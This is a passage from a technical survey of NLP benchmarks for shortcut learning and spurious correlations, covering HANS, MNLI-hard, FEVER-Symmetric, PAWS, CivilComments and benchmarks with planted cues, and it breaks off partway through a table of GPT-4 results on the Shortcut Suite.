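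The subsequence shortcut is to treat a premise as entailing any unbroken run of its words. For example, "The senator near the lawyer danced" contains the run "the lawyer danced", but "the lawyer" is part of the phrase "near the lawyer", and the subject of "danced" is "the senator".

The constituent shortcut applies only to runs of words that form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" contains the clause "the actor slept", but "if" leaves open whether he did. HANS also includes items with "because", where the clause does follow, so "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran".

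Models trained on MultiNLI may learn these shortcuts because far more training pairs support them than contradict them. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. For subsequences the counts were 1,274 and 72, and for constituents 1,004 and 58. The 261 contradicting pairs may not prevent a model from learning the overlap shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate rule about negation and still rely on overlap elsewhere.

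For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. To keep the sentences plausible, they chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination. For items that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction.

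HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but many readers would assume he didn't. When a model trained on MultiNLI's three labels is tested on a non-entailed pair, either "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as correct.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, which scored 84.1% on MultiNLI. BERT got almost all the entailed HANS pairs right. On the non-entailed pairs, its accuracy averaged about 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right, although earlier research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute these failures more to the training data than to the model's design.

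RoBERTa scored 74.5% overall in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, much higher than BERT's 52.4%, which is close to the 50% that a model would get by always predicting entailment. RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed pairs varied widely, from 80.5% for lexical overlap to 40.7% for constituents and 30.2% for subsequences.

### What a HANS score can show

Templates make it easy to control the cue but produce odd sentences, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran". Some items are also hard for people, who can misread "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" as saying that the actors presented the professors, which is the hypothesis.

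McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS to see how much its odd wording matters. Three linguists averaged 97%. Of 200 Mechanical Turk workers, 105 were excluded for failing simple control questions, and the rest averaged 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MultiNLI. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). Odd wording therefore makes HANS harder, but it doesn't explain why the models' errors were almost all on non-entailed pairs.

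The 30,000 items also come from only 30 templates, which limits their variety. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed templates ranged from 0% to 50%, so a different choice of templates could have changed its score considerably.

A model can also learn the templates. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs with the same structure to MultiNLI's training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on a separate set of comparisons with different vocabulary, so some of the improvement was general. In another experiment, the added data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, and BERT then got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. A high HANS score is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the training data contained similar sentences.

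HANS scores from different papers are hard to compare. For BERT with ordinary training, Ravuru and Srivastava report 52.4%, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* reports 61.5%, *Debiasing Masks* reports 62.0%, and Li and colleagues report 62.4%. Training settings and random seeds may account for the differences. This ten-point range is larger than the gains of 5.3 to 8.2 points that *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* reports for its own methods, so a debiased model needs to be compared with a baseline from the same experiment.

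### MNLI-hard

MNLI-hard tests whether a model relies on cues in the hypothesis. It contains the MultiNLI pairs that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. These make up about 46% of MultiNLI's test examples, or roughly 4,500 pairs in a set of about 9,800. People wrote all the sentences, so MNLI-hard avoids the artificial wording of HANS.

Researchers report either accuracy on the hard pairs or the gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs. *HypoNLI* (2020) treats the gap as a measure of how well a model avoids the hypothesis-only bias. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used their own weak model to split MultiNLI in a similar way. DIIN, a neural network from 2017, scored 84.9% on their easy pairs and 66.2% on their hard ones. Li and colleagues' debiasing method raised BERT's score on MNLI-hard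 from 77.0% to 78.8%.

The choice of weak model determines which pairs count as hard, so scores on two different splits are not comparable. A stronger hypothesis-only classifier would get more pairs right and leave a smaller hard set.

A pair can also be hard without containing a misleading cue. If the hypothesis has no cue, the weak model can only guess among three labels, so about two-thirds of such pairs end up in the hard set. Annotation errors tend to end up there too, because a sensible prediction won't match a wrong label.

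Zhang, Bai and colleagues report results suggesting that hypothesis cues in the hard set are mostly uninformative, not reversed. They measured a hypothesis-only model by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On MultiNLI, the AUC was 0.89 for easy pairs and 0.50 for hard pairs. If the cues in the hard pairs had consistently pointed to the wrong label, the AUC for those pairs would have been well below 0.5.

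Accuracy on hard pairs is more informative than the gap between easy and hard pairs, because the gap can also shrink when a model gets worse. Zhang, Bai and colleagues debiased DIIN by giving less weight to training examples whose label is easy to predict from the hypothesis. One version reduced the gap on MultiNLI from 18.7 points to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.3% on hard pairs and to 64.2% on easy pairs. On SNLI, a milder version raised accuracy on hard pairs from 73.8% to 76.0%, although an 11.3-point gap remained.

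Zhang, Bai and colleagues prefer to test models on datasets that other researchers collected by a different method. Their milder debiasing raised the accuracy of a MultiNLI-trained model from 41.2% to 48.8% on one such dataset, JOCI, in which people labelled automatically paired sentences. However, a different collection method doesn't guarantee different biases. Hypothesis cues from MultiNLI were misleading on JOCI but still helped on SICK, another dataset of automatically paired sentences.

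### FEVER-Symmetric

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset with 242,911 training examples. A model reads a claim and a piece of evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. As in NLI, a claim's wording can reveal the label, especially if the claim contains a negation.

Schuster and colleagues created FEVER-Symmetric in 2019 to remove these cues. They wrote new claims and evidence so that each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. For example, a claim that an actor never won an Oscar would appear with one sentence about her winning an Oscar and another about her retiring without one. A model that reads only the claim gives the same answer both times, so it cannot score above 50%.

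The benchmark has two versions of 712 pairs each, so papers need to state which one they used. In Li and colleagues' tests, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.6% on FEVER's own development set to 55.1% on version 1 and 63.1% on version 2. The best debiasing method in their comparison, DCT, scored 63.3% and 68.4%.

With 712 pairs, a score of 63% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. Many reported gains are smaller than this. The best method in *Debiasing Masks* scored 65.8%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary BERT, a difference of about 12 pairs. Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, as does averaging over several training runs, but neither removes the uncertainty from having so few pairs.

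### PAWS

Quora Question Pairs has 363,846 training pairs of questions from the website Quora. The task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, meaning they ask the same thing. High word overlap is a sign of a duplicate in this dataset, so a model can learn to rely on it.

Researchers at Google released PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) in 2019 to test for this shortcut. They swapped words to produce pairs like "Is Java faster than Python?" and "Is Python faster than Java?" They also translated sentences into another language and back to produce paraphrases with similar wording, and had people judge the results. The test set based on Quora questions has 677 pairs.

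In Li and colleagues' comparison, BERT scored 91.0% on ordinary Quora questions but 33.5% on PAWS. A method that gives less weight to biased training examples had the highest PAWS score, 57.4%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions to 85.2%.

These scores are hard to interpret because the two labels are not equally common. In *Debiasing Masks*, BERT classified 23.4% of the non-duplicates and 44.3% of all pairs correctly. If it recognised every duplicate, about 27% of the pairs must be duplicates. If it missed some, the share is higher, but probably not by much, since a model that relies on overlap will recognise nearly all duplicates. A model that always answered "not duplicate" would then score about 70%, well above the best method in Li and colleagues' comparison.

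*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* reports a separate F1 score for each label. Reweighting the training examples raised BERT's F1 for non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9, but lowered it for duplicates from 48.7 to 43.7. On ordinary Quora questions, F1 for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 75.7. The debiased model seems to have relied less on word overlap, but it also became worse at recognising real duplicates. Similarly, in *Debiasing Masks*, accuracy on non-duplicates rose by 5.2 points while overall accuracy barely changed, so additional errors on duplicates must have roughly cancelled out the gain.

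### Negation groups in MultiNLI

In 2019, BERT scored 65.7% on the worst of Sagawa and colleagues' six negation groups. Ravuru and Srivastava report 62.1% for BERT and 71.3% for RoBERTa, rising to 73.9% and 77.0% after the most successful debiasing. Their results are not directly comparable with the 2019 score, because Sagawa and colleagues made their own training and test sets from MultiNLI, while Ravuru and Srivastava used its original development set.

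The worst group has only 87 examples, too few to distinguish between good methods. Three debiasing methods had the same average score for RoBERTa, 77.01%, because each got an average of 67 examples right over three training runs.

The groups also depend on the list of negation words. Sagawa and colleagues counted "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", but left out "not". The list in *Debiasing Masks* includes "not" and contractions such as "don't", so the same pair can belong to different groups in different papers.

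A model that improves on HANS doesn't necessarily improve on negation, even though both tests evaluate models trained on MultiNLI. One debiasing method in *Debiasing Masks* raised BERT's HANS score from 62.0% to 67.8% but lowered its accuracy on negated entailments from 78.5% to 72.4%. A version that targeted hypothesis-only cues raised the two scores to 64.3% and 79.0%. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI also lacks convergent validity, meaning that it doesn't agree well with results on other benchmarks for spurious correlations.

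### CivilComments-WILDS

CivilComments-WILDS tests whether a toxicity classifier relies on mentions of particular groups of people. It is part of WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. Human annotators rated the comments for toxicity and recorded which identities each one mentioned.

The benchmark uses eight identity categories: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each category with the two labels gives 16 groups. The groups overlap. For example, a comment about Muslim women belongs to both the Muslim and female categories.

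In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests on CivilComments, BERT had an average accuracy of 92.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% after ordinary training. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was lower, at 55.7%, although RoBERTa did 9.2 points better than BERT on the MultiNLI groups. Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa. A 2023 study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The same kind of retraining lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, so success on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of success on the other.

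A low worst-group score on CivilComments may partly reflect a model's general tendency to label comments harmless, and does not necessarily mean that the model treats identity terms as toxic. After ordinary training, the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, which the model too often labelled harmless, whereas the usual concern is that a classifier will flag harmless comments about minorities. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, so a model can reach a high average accuracy while missing many toxic ones.

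Debiasing can also move errors from one group to another. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT together with a simple model given only suspected cues, to reduce how much BERT learned from those cues. In one run the cues were the patterns UNMASK had found, and in another they were single words, all insults. Compared with the average of the simpler alternatives, BERT trained with UNMASK's patterns was more accurate on all eight groups of harmless comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% in the run with insults.

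The two debiased models had more even accuracy across the 16 groups than the ordinarily trained model, but about the same average accuracy (77.6% and 78.1%, compared with 77.7%). Worst-group accuracy can't determine which model is preferable, because that depends on whether it is worse to flag a harmless comment or to miss an abusive one. Papers should therefore report all 16 accuracies along with the lowest.

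### Other tasks and languages

All six benchmarks are in English, and three test models trained on MultiNLI. FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS also involve comparing two short texts. A method that suits the habits of MultiNLI's writers can therefore do well on much of this collection without being useful for other tasks.

Question answering has had a comparable test since 2017, when Jia and Liang modified SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. *Debiasing Masks* describes how they inserted distractor sentences into the passages so that common surface cues would lead a model to the wrong answer. The modified dataset resembles a challenge set, but it tests whether any similar-looking sentence distracts a model, not whether the model relies on one correlation between a feature and a label.

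Some benchmarks also have counterparts in other languages, such as PAWS-X, which contains human translations of PAWS pairs into six languages, including Chinese and German. Li and colleagues, *Debiasing Masks* and *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* do not include PAWS-X in their debiasing comparisons.

Translating a benchmark may not preserve the shortcut it tests. "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" contain the same words in English, but in Russian the nouns change their endings when they swap roles as subject and object. The word overlap is then incomplete, and a model could fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to the English shortcut. A benchmark in another language therefore has to be based on biases in that language's training data.

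## Benchmarks with correlations introduced on purpose

The link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI was unplanned, and nobody can make it stronger or weaker to see how a model responds. Researchers who want that control create a correlation themselves by inserting text, rewriting whole texts, attaching markers to common words or selecting examples from an existing dataset. They then know which texts contain the cue, can train models at several correlation strengths and can reverse the correlation in the test data.

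### Inserting and rewriting text

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two methods to build a benchmark with seven types of shortcut in three classes. Each type correlates a different cue with the label.

| Class | Type | Cue for higher labels | Cue for lower labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | The word "honestly" | No such word |
| Occurrence | Synonym | One of 15 phrases, such as "frankly speaking" | No such phrase |
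| Occurrence | Category | A sentence naming a country | A sentence naming a city |
| Style | Register | Formal language | Casual language |
| Style | Author | Imitation of Shakespeare | Imitation of Hemingway |
| Concept | Occurrence | A passage about a beer's aroma | A passage about its appearance |
| Concept | Correlation | Praise for the aroma | Criticism of the aroma |

The occurrence and style classes use two datasets. One consists of Yelp reviews rated from 1 to 5, with each rating equally common and 9,500 reviews for training. The other comes from Go Emotions, a collection of short comments labelled with 28 emotions. Zhou, Tang and colleagues kept four of these emotions (neutral, amusement, joy and excitement), which left 1,619 training examples. The concept class uses beer reviews with separate ratings for aroma, appearance and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

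For the single-term type, they deleted every "honestly" and then reinserted the word at a rate that depends on the label. On Yelp, the base probability of insertion rises by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. On Go Emotions, it rises in equal steps from 0% for neutral comments to 100% for excited ones. A strength parameter λ multiplies all these probabilities. The training sets use a λ of 1, 0.8 or 0.6, while the test sets always use 1. The anti-biased test set reverses the base probabilities, so every one-star review contains "honestly" and no five-star review does.

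The category type adds an opening sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo." The countries and cities in the test sets never appear in training, so a model that has only memorised the training names can't use the cue.

The concept types insert passages from real reviews. The model predicts the palate rating of a text that combines a palate review with a review of another aspect. In the occurrence type, texts with higher palate ratings are more likely to include an aroma passage, regardless of its content. In the correlation type, each palate review comes with an aroma review with the same rating. The anti-biased test set pairs high palate ratings with low aroma ratings and vice versa.

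Zhou, Tang and colleagues knew of no classification dataset that varied style deliberately, so they had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, rewrite the texts for the style types. The prompts asked for complex sentences and professional language, for short sentences and spoken words, or for an imitation of one of the two authors. One rewrite turned "Great balance. Awesome mouthfeel." into a sentence about a beer's "remarkable equilibrium on the palate". The style types reflect a plausible bias, since professional critics may write more formally than other reviewers and give lower ratings. Rewriting is slow, so the Yelp training sets for style contain only 4,500 reviews.

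### What λ controls

Zhou, Tang and colleagues describe a larger λ as a stronger shortcut, but λ doesn't change how well the word "honestly" indicates a high rating. On Yelp, the five base probabilities add up to 2.5. Since the ratings are equally common, the chance that a review with the word has a rating of 5 is

P(5 | word) = λ / (2.5λ) = 0.4

The λ cancels out. A review with the word also never has a rating of 1, at any λ. What changes is how often the word occurs and what its absence reveals:

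P(1 | no word) = 1 / (5 − 2.5λ)

This probability is 0.4 when λ is 1 and about 0.29 when λ is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for a review picked at random. The table also shows the mutual information between the word and the rating, which combines the evidence from the word's presence and absence, and the difference in BERT's accuracy between the ordinary and anti-biased test sets.

| λ | Reviews with the word | P(5 given word) | P(1 given no word) | Mutual information | Fall in BERT's accuracy |
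|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 bits | 27.0 points |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 bits | 8.5 points |
| 0.6 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 bits | 2.8 points |

The correlation weakens as λ falls, but BERT's reliance on it falls much faster. One likely reason is that when λ is 1, every five-star review contains the word, so a model can rule out a rating of 5 whenever the word is missing. When λ is 0.6, that rule fails for 40% of five-star reviews, and the model has to recognise them from the rest of the text.

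The same formulas apply to the category and register types, with "country" or "formal" in place of the word. In the concept correlation type, λ is the probability that the aroma and palate ratings match, so a λ of 0.8 doesn't mean the same strength for every type. To make a cue less reliable but equally common, a designer has to change the base probabilities rather than λ.

### How models responded

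BERT trained on Go Emotions with "honestly" inserted at a λ of 1 labelled 91.4% of the ordinary test comments correctly, but only 20.3% of the anti-biased ones. It scored 88.8% on the same comments without the word, so the comments themselves were not too difficult.

The size of this fall depends partly on how common each emotion is. Macro F1, which gives every label equal weight, fell less, from 83.4 to 35.3. This difference would arise if most of the comments were neutral, since neutral comments never contain the word in training but always contain it in the anti-biased set.

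Zhou, Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models and tested three methods meant to make models robust. Two, A2R and CR, select the parts of a text that should justify the label and base the prediction on them. The third, AFR, trains BERT until it overfits, gives more weight to examples from poorly represented groups and retrains only the final layer. The table shows how many points of macro F1 some of the models lost between the ordinary and anti-biased test sets. The first five rows are for Go Emotions and the last two for beer reviews.

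| Shortcut type | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term | 48.1 | 32.0 | 22.9 | 15.0 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| Synonym | 33.7 | 8.4 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 44.8 |
| Category | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| Register | 49.1 | 35.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 18.5 | 49.0 |
| Author | 45.1 | 31.3 | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.2 | 42.6 |
| Concept occurrence | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
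| Concept correlation | 21.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 21.2 | 22.2 |

The Llama models mostly lost fewer points than BERT, and the country and city sentences barely affected them. Style affected them much more. On Go Emotions, they lost over 30 points from each type of style shortcut. Llama 3 was not consistently more robust than Llama 2. On Yelp, for instance, it lost 25.1 points from the register shortcut, compared with 3.0 for Llama 2 7B. Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that better models may also be better at picking up subtle features, including spurious ones.

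Their evidence on model size is less clear. With "honestly" on Yelp, Llama 2 13B fell from 72.3 to 16.1, the biggest loss of any Llama model. But this fall was not statistically significant, so the results probably varied widely between training runs. On Go Emotions, the 13B model lost only 11.0 points with the same word, about a third as many as the 7B model.

A2R was almost unaffected by the category shortcut on both datasets, probably because it selects whole sentences and can leave out the one that names the place. On Yelp, it did worse than BERT on both style types, in which the cue is spread across the whole text and can't be removed by leaving out one sentence.

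As with MNLI-hard, a smaller difference between two test sets doesn't always mean a better model. When the word "honestly" was the introduced bias in Go Emotions, CR lost fewer points than BERT, but it scored only 48.3 on the ordinary test and 17.5 on the anti-biased test, where BERT scored 35.3.

To check what BERT had learned, Zhou, Tang and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word in a text contributes to a prediction. In 100 Yelp reviews, "honestly" contributed 1.58 on average towards the highest rating, while the other words averaged close to zero. After training with a λ of 0.8, the word's contribution was 0.53. These figures support the explanation that BERT relies on the inserted word, and does so less when λ is lower.

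### Marking common words

Some readers might take an inserted word such as "honestly" as information about the review, because the word has a meaning. Veitch and colleagues avoid this in their test by attaching meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and", so the correct label stays the same. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark built from positive and negative Amazon and Yelp reviews.

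A marked review contains words like "thexxxx" or "andyyyy". In the training data, 90% of negative reviews have the "xxxx" suffix and 10% have "yyyy", with the proportions reversed for positive reviews. To make sure the cue is present, Yu and colleagues used only reviews with "the" or "and" in the first 30 words, at least twice for Amazon and once for Yelp. They sampled 5,000 reviews per class for training and validation and 2,000 per class for testing. In the five test sets, the suffix matches the label in 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of reviews, respectively.

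The strength of this correlation is easier to interpret than λ. Every review has one of the two suffixes and the two labels are equally common, so at 90%, guessing the label from the suffix alone is right nine times out of ten. The table compares the F1 scores of this rule and three ways of training BERT on the Amazon reviews. Causal fine-tuning (CFT), Yu and colleagues' own method, tries to separate stable features of a text from those that may change between datasets. Weight averaging (SWA) averages the model's parameters from several points in training.

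| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix alone | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 92.4 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 49.3 |
| CFT | 92.4 | 83.2 | 74.3 | 65.2 | 56.4 |
| SWA | 92.2 | 84.0 | 75.8 | 67.7 | 59.8 |

The scores in each row fall almost exactly on a straight line, as expected for a weighted average of two group accuracies. If F1 is roughly equal to accuracy on these balanced test sets, the scores for ordinary training imply an accuracy of about 98% on reviews where the suffix agrees with the label and about 44% on those where it doesn't. Accuracy on the second group is about 52% for CFT and 56% for SWA. The five test sets therefore add little to these two group accuracies. Varying the correlation in the training data, as Zhou, Tang and colleagues did with λ, gives information that a single trained model can't provide.

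SWA did better than CFT on the misleading reviews, even though SWA wasn't designed for this problem. When Yu and colleagues made the marking four and eight times as heavy, CFT did better than SWA, but by at most 1.3 points. So the ranking of two debiasing methods can depend on how conspicuous the designers made the cue.

A second version replaces the suffixes with markers that name a source, "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy". It imitates a dataset that combines mostly positive reviews from one website with mostly negative ones from another. When the correlation fell from 90% to 10%, the F1 score dropped from 91.4 to 37.8 for ordinary training and from 90.6 to 49.2 for CFT. Here CFT also did slightly better than SWA, which scored 47.4 at 10%.

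### Selecting examples

Designers can also create a correlation without changing any text, by leaving out examples that contradict it. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) does this with subjects that reviewers mention, such as food, price or music. The paper calls these subjects concepts because many different words can express each one. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, a model may label a review of a disappointing "Thai steak" positive, even if the words "Thai" and "steak" never appeared in training.

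Selecting texts requires knowing which ones mention the concept. Human annotators labelled CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. For four other datasets, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label each text twice and kept only the labels that were the same both times. For mentions of service in CEBaB, GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among the annotators.

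For each concept, they then built a biased training set by keeping only the texts with the more common label among those that mention it. For shoe reviews on Amazon, for example, they kept positive reviews that mention colour and removed negative ones. They measured the effect on a model with two labels as

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

Here Δ₁ is the model's accuracy on positive texts with the concept minus its accuracy on positive texts without it, and Δ₀ is the same difference for negative texts. Suppose mentioning music raises accuracy on positive film reviews from 90% to 95% but lowers it on negative ones from 90% to 83%. Bias@C is then 5 − (−7), or 12 points. A positive value means the concept pushes predictions towards the positive label. If the concept lowers accuracy by about the same amount on positive and negative texts, the value is near zero.

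DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a Bias@C of 1.4 for colour after training on the original shoe reviews and 15.0 after training on the biased set. Its accuracy on a balanced set of reviews that mention colour fell from 55.5% to 48.2%. In IMDB film reviews, Bias@C for acting rose from 3.7 to 8.7.

For music in the same film reviews, however, Bias@C fell from 12.1 to 8.3. The original reviews that mention music were already mostly positive, so a model trained on them was biased before any selection. Removing the remaining counter-examples should have strengthened this bias, so the fall suggests that Bias@C also reflects other differences between the training sets.

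Zhou, Xu and colleagues think models generalise from some words to a whole concept because the models represent related words similarly. After training on shoe reviews, DistilBERT's representations of size-related words, such as "small" and "sizing", formed clusters. This may also explain how BERT could use the category shortcut with countries that did not appear in training.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) later reused this design to study methods that train a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. It tested whether these methods strengthen or weaken unwanted behaviours a model already has, including reliance on a spurious correlation. The training set contains 4,038 examples from CEBaB, limited to positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, so mentioning ambiance perfectly predicts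 positive sentiment. The test set contains 4,279 counter-examples, and the score is the share of them on which the model follows the ambiance pattern.

Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the biased reviews, then trained the models further on answers that five consistency methods had generated or selected. Reliance on ambiance fell in about half of 173 runs and rose in the rest, so these methods had no systematic effect. The test has a weakness like the one in HANS. Every item is a counter-example, so a model that is bad at recognising sentiment will also appear to follow the pattern on many of them. The score therefore needs to be compared with results on reviews where the pattern gives the right answer.

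Selecting existing examples keeps the text natural, but it can link features other than the intended cue to the label. Reviewers who mention ambiance may also write longer reviews or visit more expensive restaurants. A filter based on ambiance would then link length and price to the label too, and a model that fails on the counter-examples may have learned one of those cues instead. Inserting a word avoids this problem because the designers control its position and frequency.

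Designers can also select examples to strengthen a bias that a dataset already contains. In 2023, Reif and Schwartz proposed bias-amplified splits, which are made by automatically dividing an existing dataset into a training set of mostly biased examples and an anti-biased test set. They argue that filtering biased examples out of the training data hides whether a model can overcome a bias, since some biases will always remain. In their experiments, these splits were harder for models than the original splits and even handwritten challenge sets. As with MNLI-hard, though, automatic selection may put ambiguous or wrongly labelled examples in the test set.

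### Are planted cues easier to learn?

Testing a model on a planted cue such as "thexxxx" is useful mainly if the result predicts how the model responds to biases that arise by accident. Planted cues may be easier to learn than natural ones because they have a fixed form and stand out from the rest of the text. Zhou, Tang and colleagues raise this objection to earlier benchmarks that add letters, punctuation or words to the start or end of a text, which they consider unrealistically simple. However, their own category shortcut also puts a standard sentence at the start of every text.

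Yu and colleagues showed that a model can use a planted cue without taking context into account. They trained a version of their model to predict sentiment only from averages of BERT's word representations before BERT adds context. Its scores on the five Amazon test sets were 89.8, 70.5, 51.1, 31.7 and 12.4, almost exactly what the suffix alone would produce. Using cues such as word overlap or the grammatical constructions in HANS requires comparing two sentences or knowing something about their structure, so a model could resist one kind of cue and still rely on the other.

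There is also evidence that planted cues aren't always easy to learn. Yu and colleagues report that it can take considerable effort to make a model adopt one, because pretrained models are robust to many changes in the text. The Llama models were almost unaffected by the country and city sentences on Go Emotions, although these are among the most conspicuous cues in the benchmark. Naturally occurring words can also have a large effect. In Chew and colleagues' filtered reviews, the words "book" and "movie" were enough to bring a model's performance close to chance.

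BERT's accuracy fell by 12.4 and 21.7 points on the beer reviews, where the inserted passages came from real reviewers, and by a similar 18.7 to 27.0 points on Yelp, where words and sentences were inserted. The much larger falls were on Go Emotions, so the dataset may matter as much as the type of cue, and the beer review results don't show that natural text produces weaker shortcuts. A fair comparison would plant a cue and select a natural one in the same corpus, with the same frequency and correlation strength, but none of these papers does this.

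### Traces of the rewriting model

Rewriting produces subtler cues than insertion, but the language model may change more than the style. Zhou, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the rewritten training texts with the originals on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores for preserving the writer's attitude, which determines the label, ranged from 4.04 to 4.20, except for the Hemingway imitations of Yelp reviews, which scored 5.00. The researchers take these scores as evidence of high quality, but a 4 on their scale means that the attitudes are only 75% similar. They also acknowledge that rewriting may change the correct label of some reviews, especially those with middling ratings.

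BERT's results suggest that the imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway lost some of the original emotion. On the ordinary Go Emotions test, its accuracy was 73.7% for these texts, even though the author cue should have helped it, and 89.1% to 91.5% for the other four types. The formal and casual versions, at 89.1%, apparently lost less emotion.

Llama 2 rewrote all the texts in the style datasets, so only wording patterns that differ between the two prompts can reveal the label. One imitation of Shakespeare in the benchmark begins with "Hark!" and includes "dost" and "thine". A model could learn to rely on a few such words without recognising the style as a whole, which would make the author shortcut another version of the synonym shortcut. Comparing word frequencies in the two sets of rewritten texts would show how serious this problem is.

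With a weaker correlation (λ of 0.6), BERT's accuracy on Go Emotions still fell by 18.6 points for author type and 12.6 for register, compared with 5.5 for the inserted "honestly". Style may be a more dependable cue than a single word because it affects many words in a text. However, the shortcut may not explain the whole fall, because the ordinary and anti-biased sets contain different versions of the texts, and one version may be harder to classify. Checking this would require running the same tests on a model trained on rewritten texts with no link between style and label.

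Yu and colleagues chose not to use a language model to create their data because of the cost and because the results are hard to reproduce. They say that five training runs at several correlation strengths would require many separately edited datasets. This is less of a problem if designers rewrite each text once in each style and save both versions. They can then create any correlation strength by choosing which version of each text to include, and people can check once whether the rewriting changed the correct label.

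## Testing prompted language models for shortcuts

To find out whether BERT has learned a shortcut, researchers can count how often "not" appears in training examples labelled as contradictions, build a test set that breaks the pattern, and train a second model on data without the correlation. With most prompted large language models, they can only build the test set, because these models are trained on trillions of tokens that developers rarely publish. If such a model mislabels a hypothesis containing "not", outsiders can't check whether its training data linked negation to contradiction.

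Researchers have responded by testing for shortcuts known from older models, placing a correlation in the prompt, and studying models with public training data. Some also train small models on invented facts.

### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested for known shortcuts with a collection called Shortcut Suite. Its Standard set contains 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with equally common labels. Six other sets each target one shortcut:

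- **Lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent:** 3,000 pairs for each shortcut, taken from the challenge set HANS, half of them entailed.
- **Negation:** Standard pairs with a phrase such as "and green is not red" at the end of the hypothesis.
- **Position:** Standard pairs with a phrase such as "red is red" repeated at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- **Style:** Standard pairs whose premises a program has rewritten in the style of the Bible.

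The tests covered eight models and four kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task description, while a few-shot prompt adds solved examples, here three from MultiNLI. Each also had a chain-of-thought version, with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. For the HANS sets, the first number is for entailed pairs and the second for non-entailed ones.

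| Test set | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot, chain of thought | Few-shot, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Lexical overlap | 96.7 / 100.0 | 96.7 / 99.3 | 94.0 / 100.0 | 95.3 / 100.0 |
| Subsequence | 95.8 / 73.5 | 91.3 / 71.3 | 98.0 / 61.3 | 94.7 / 66.0 |
| Constituent | 96.7 / 80.0 | 94.0 / 92.0 | 96.0 / 94.0 | 95.3 / 88.0 |
| Negation | 54.3 | 49.7 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
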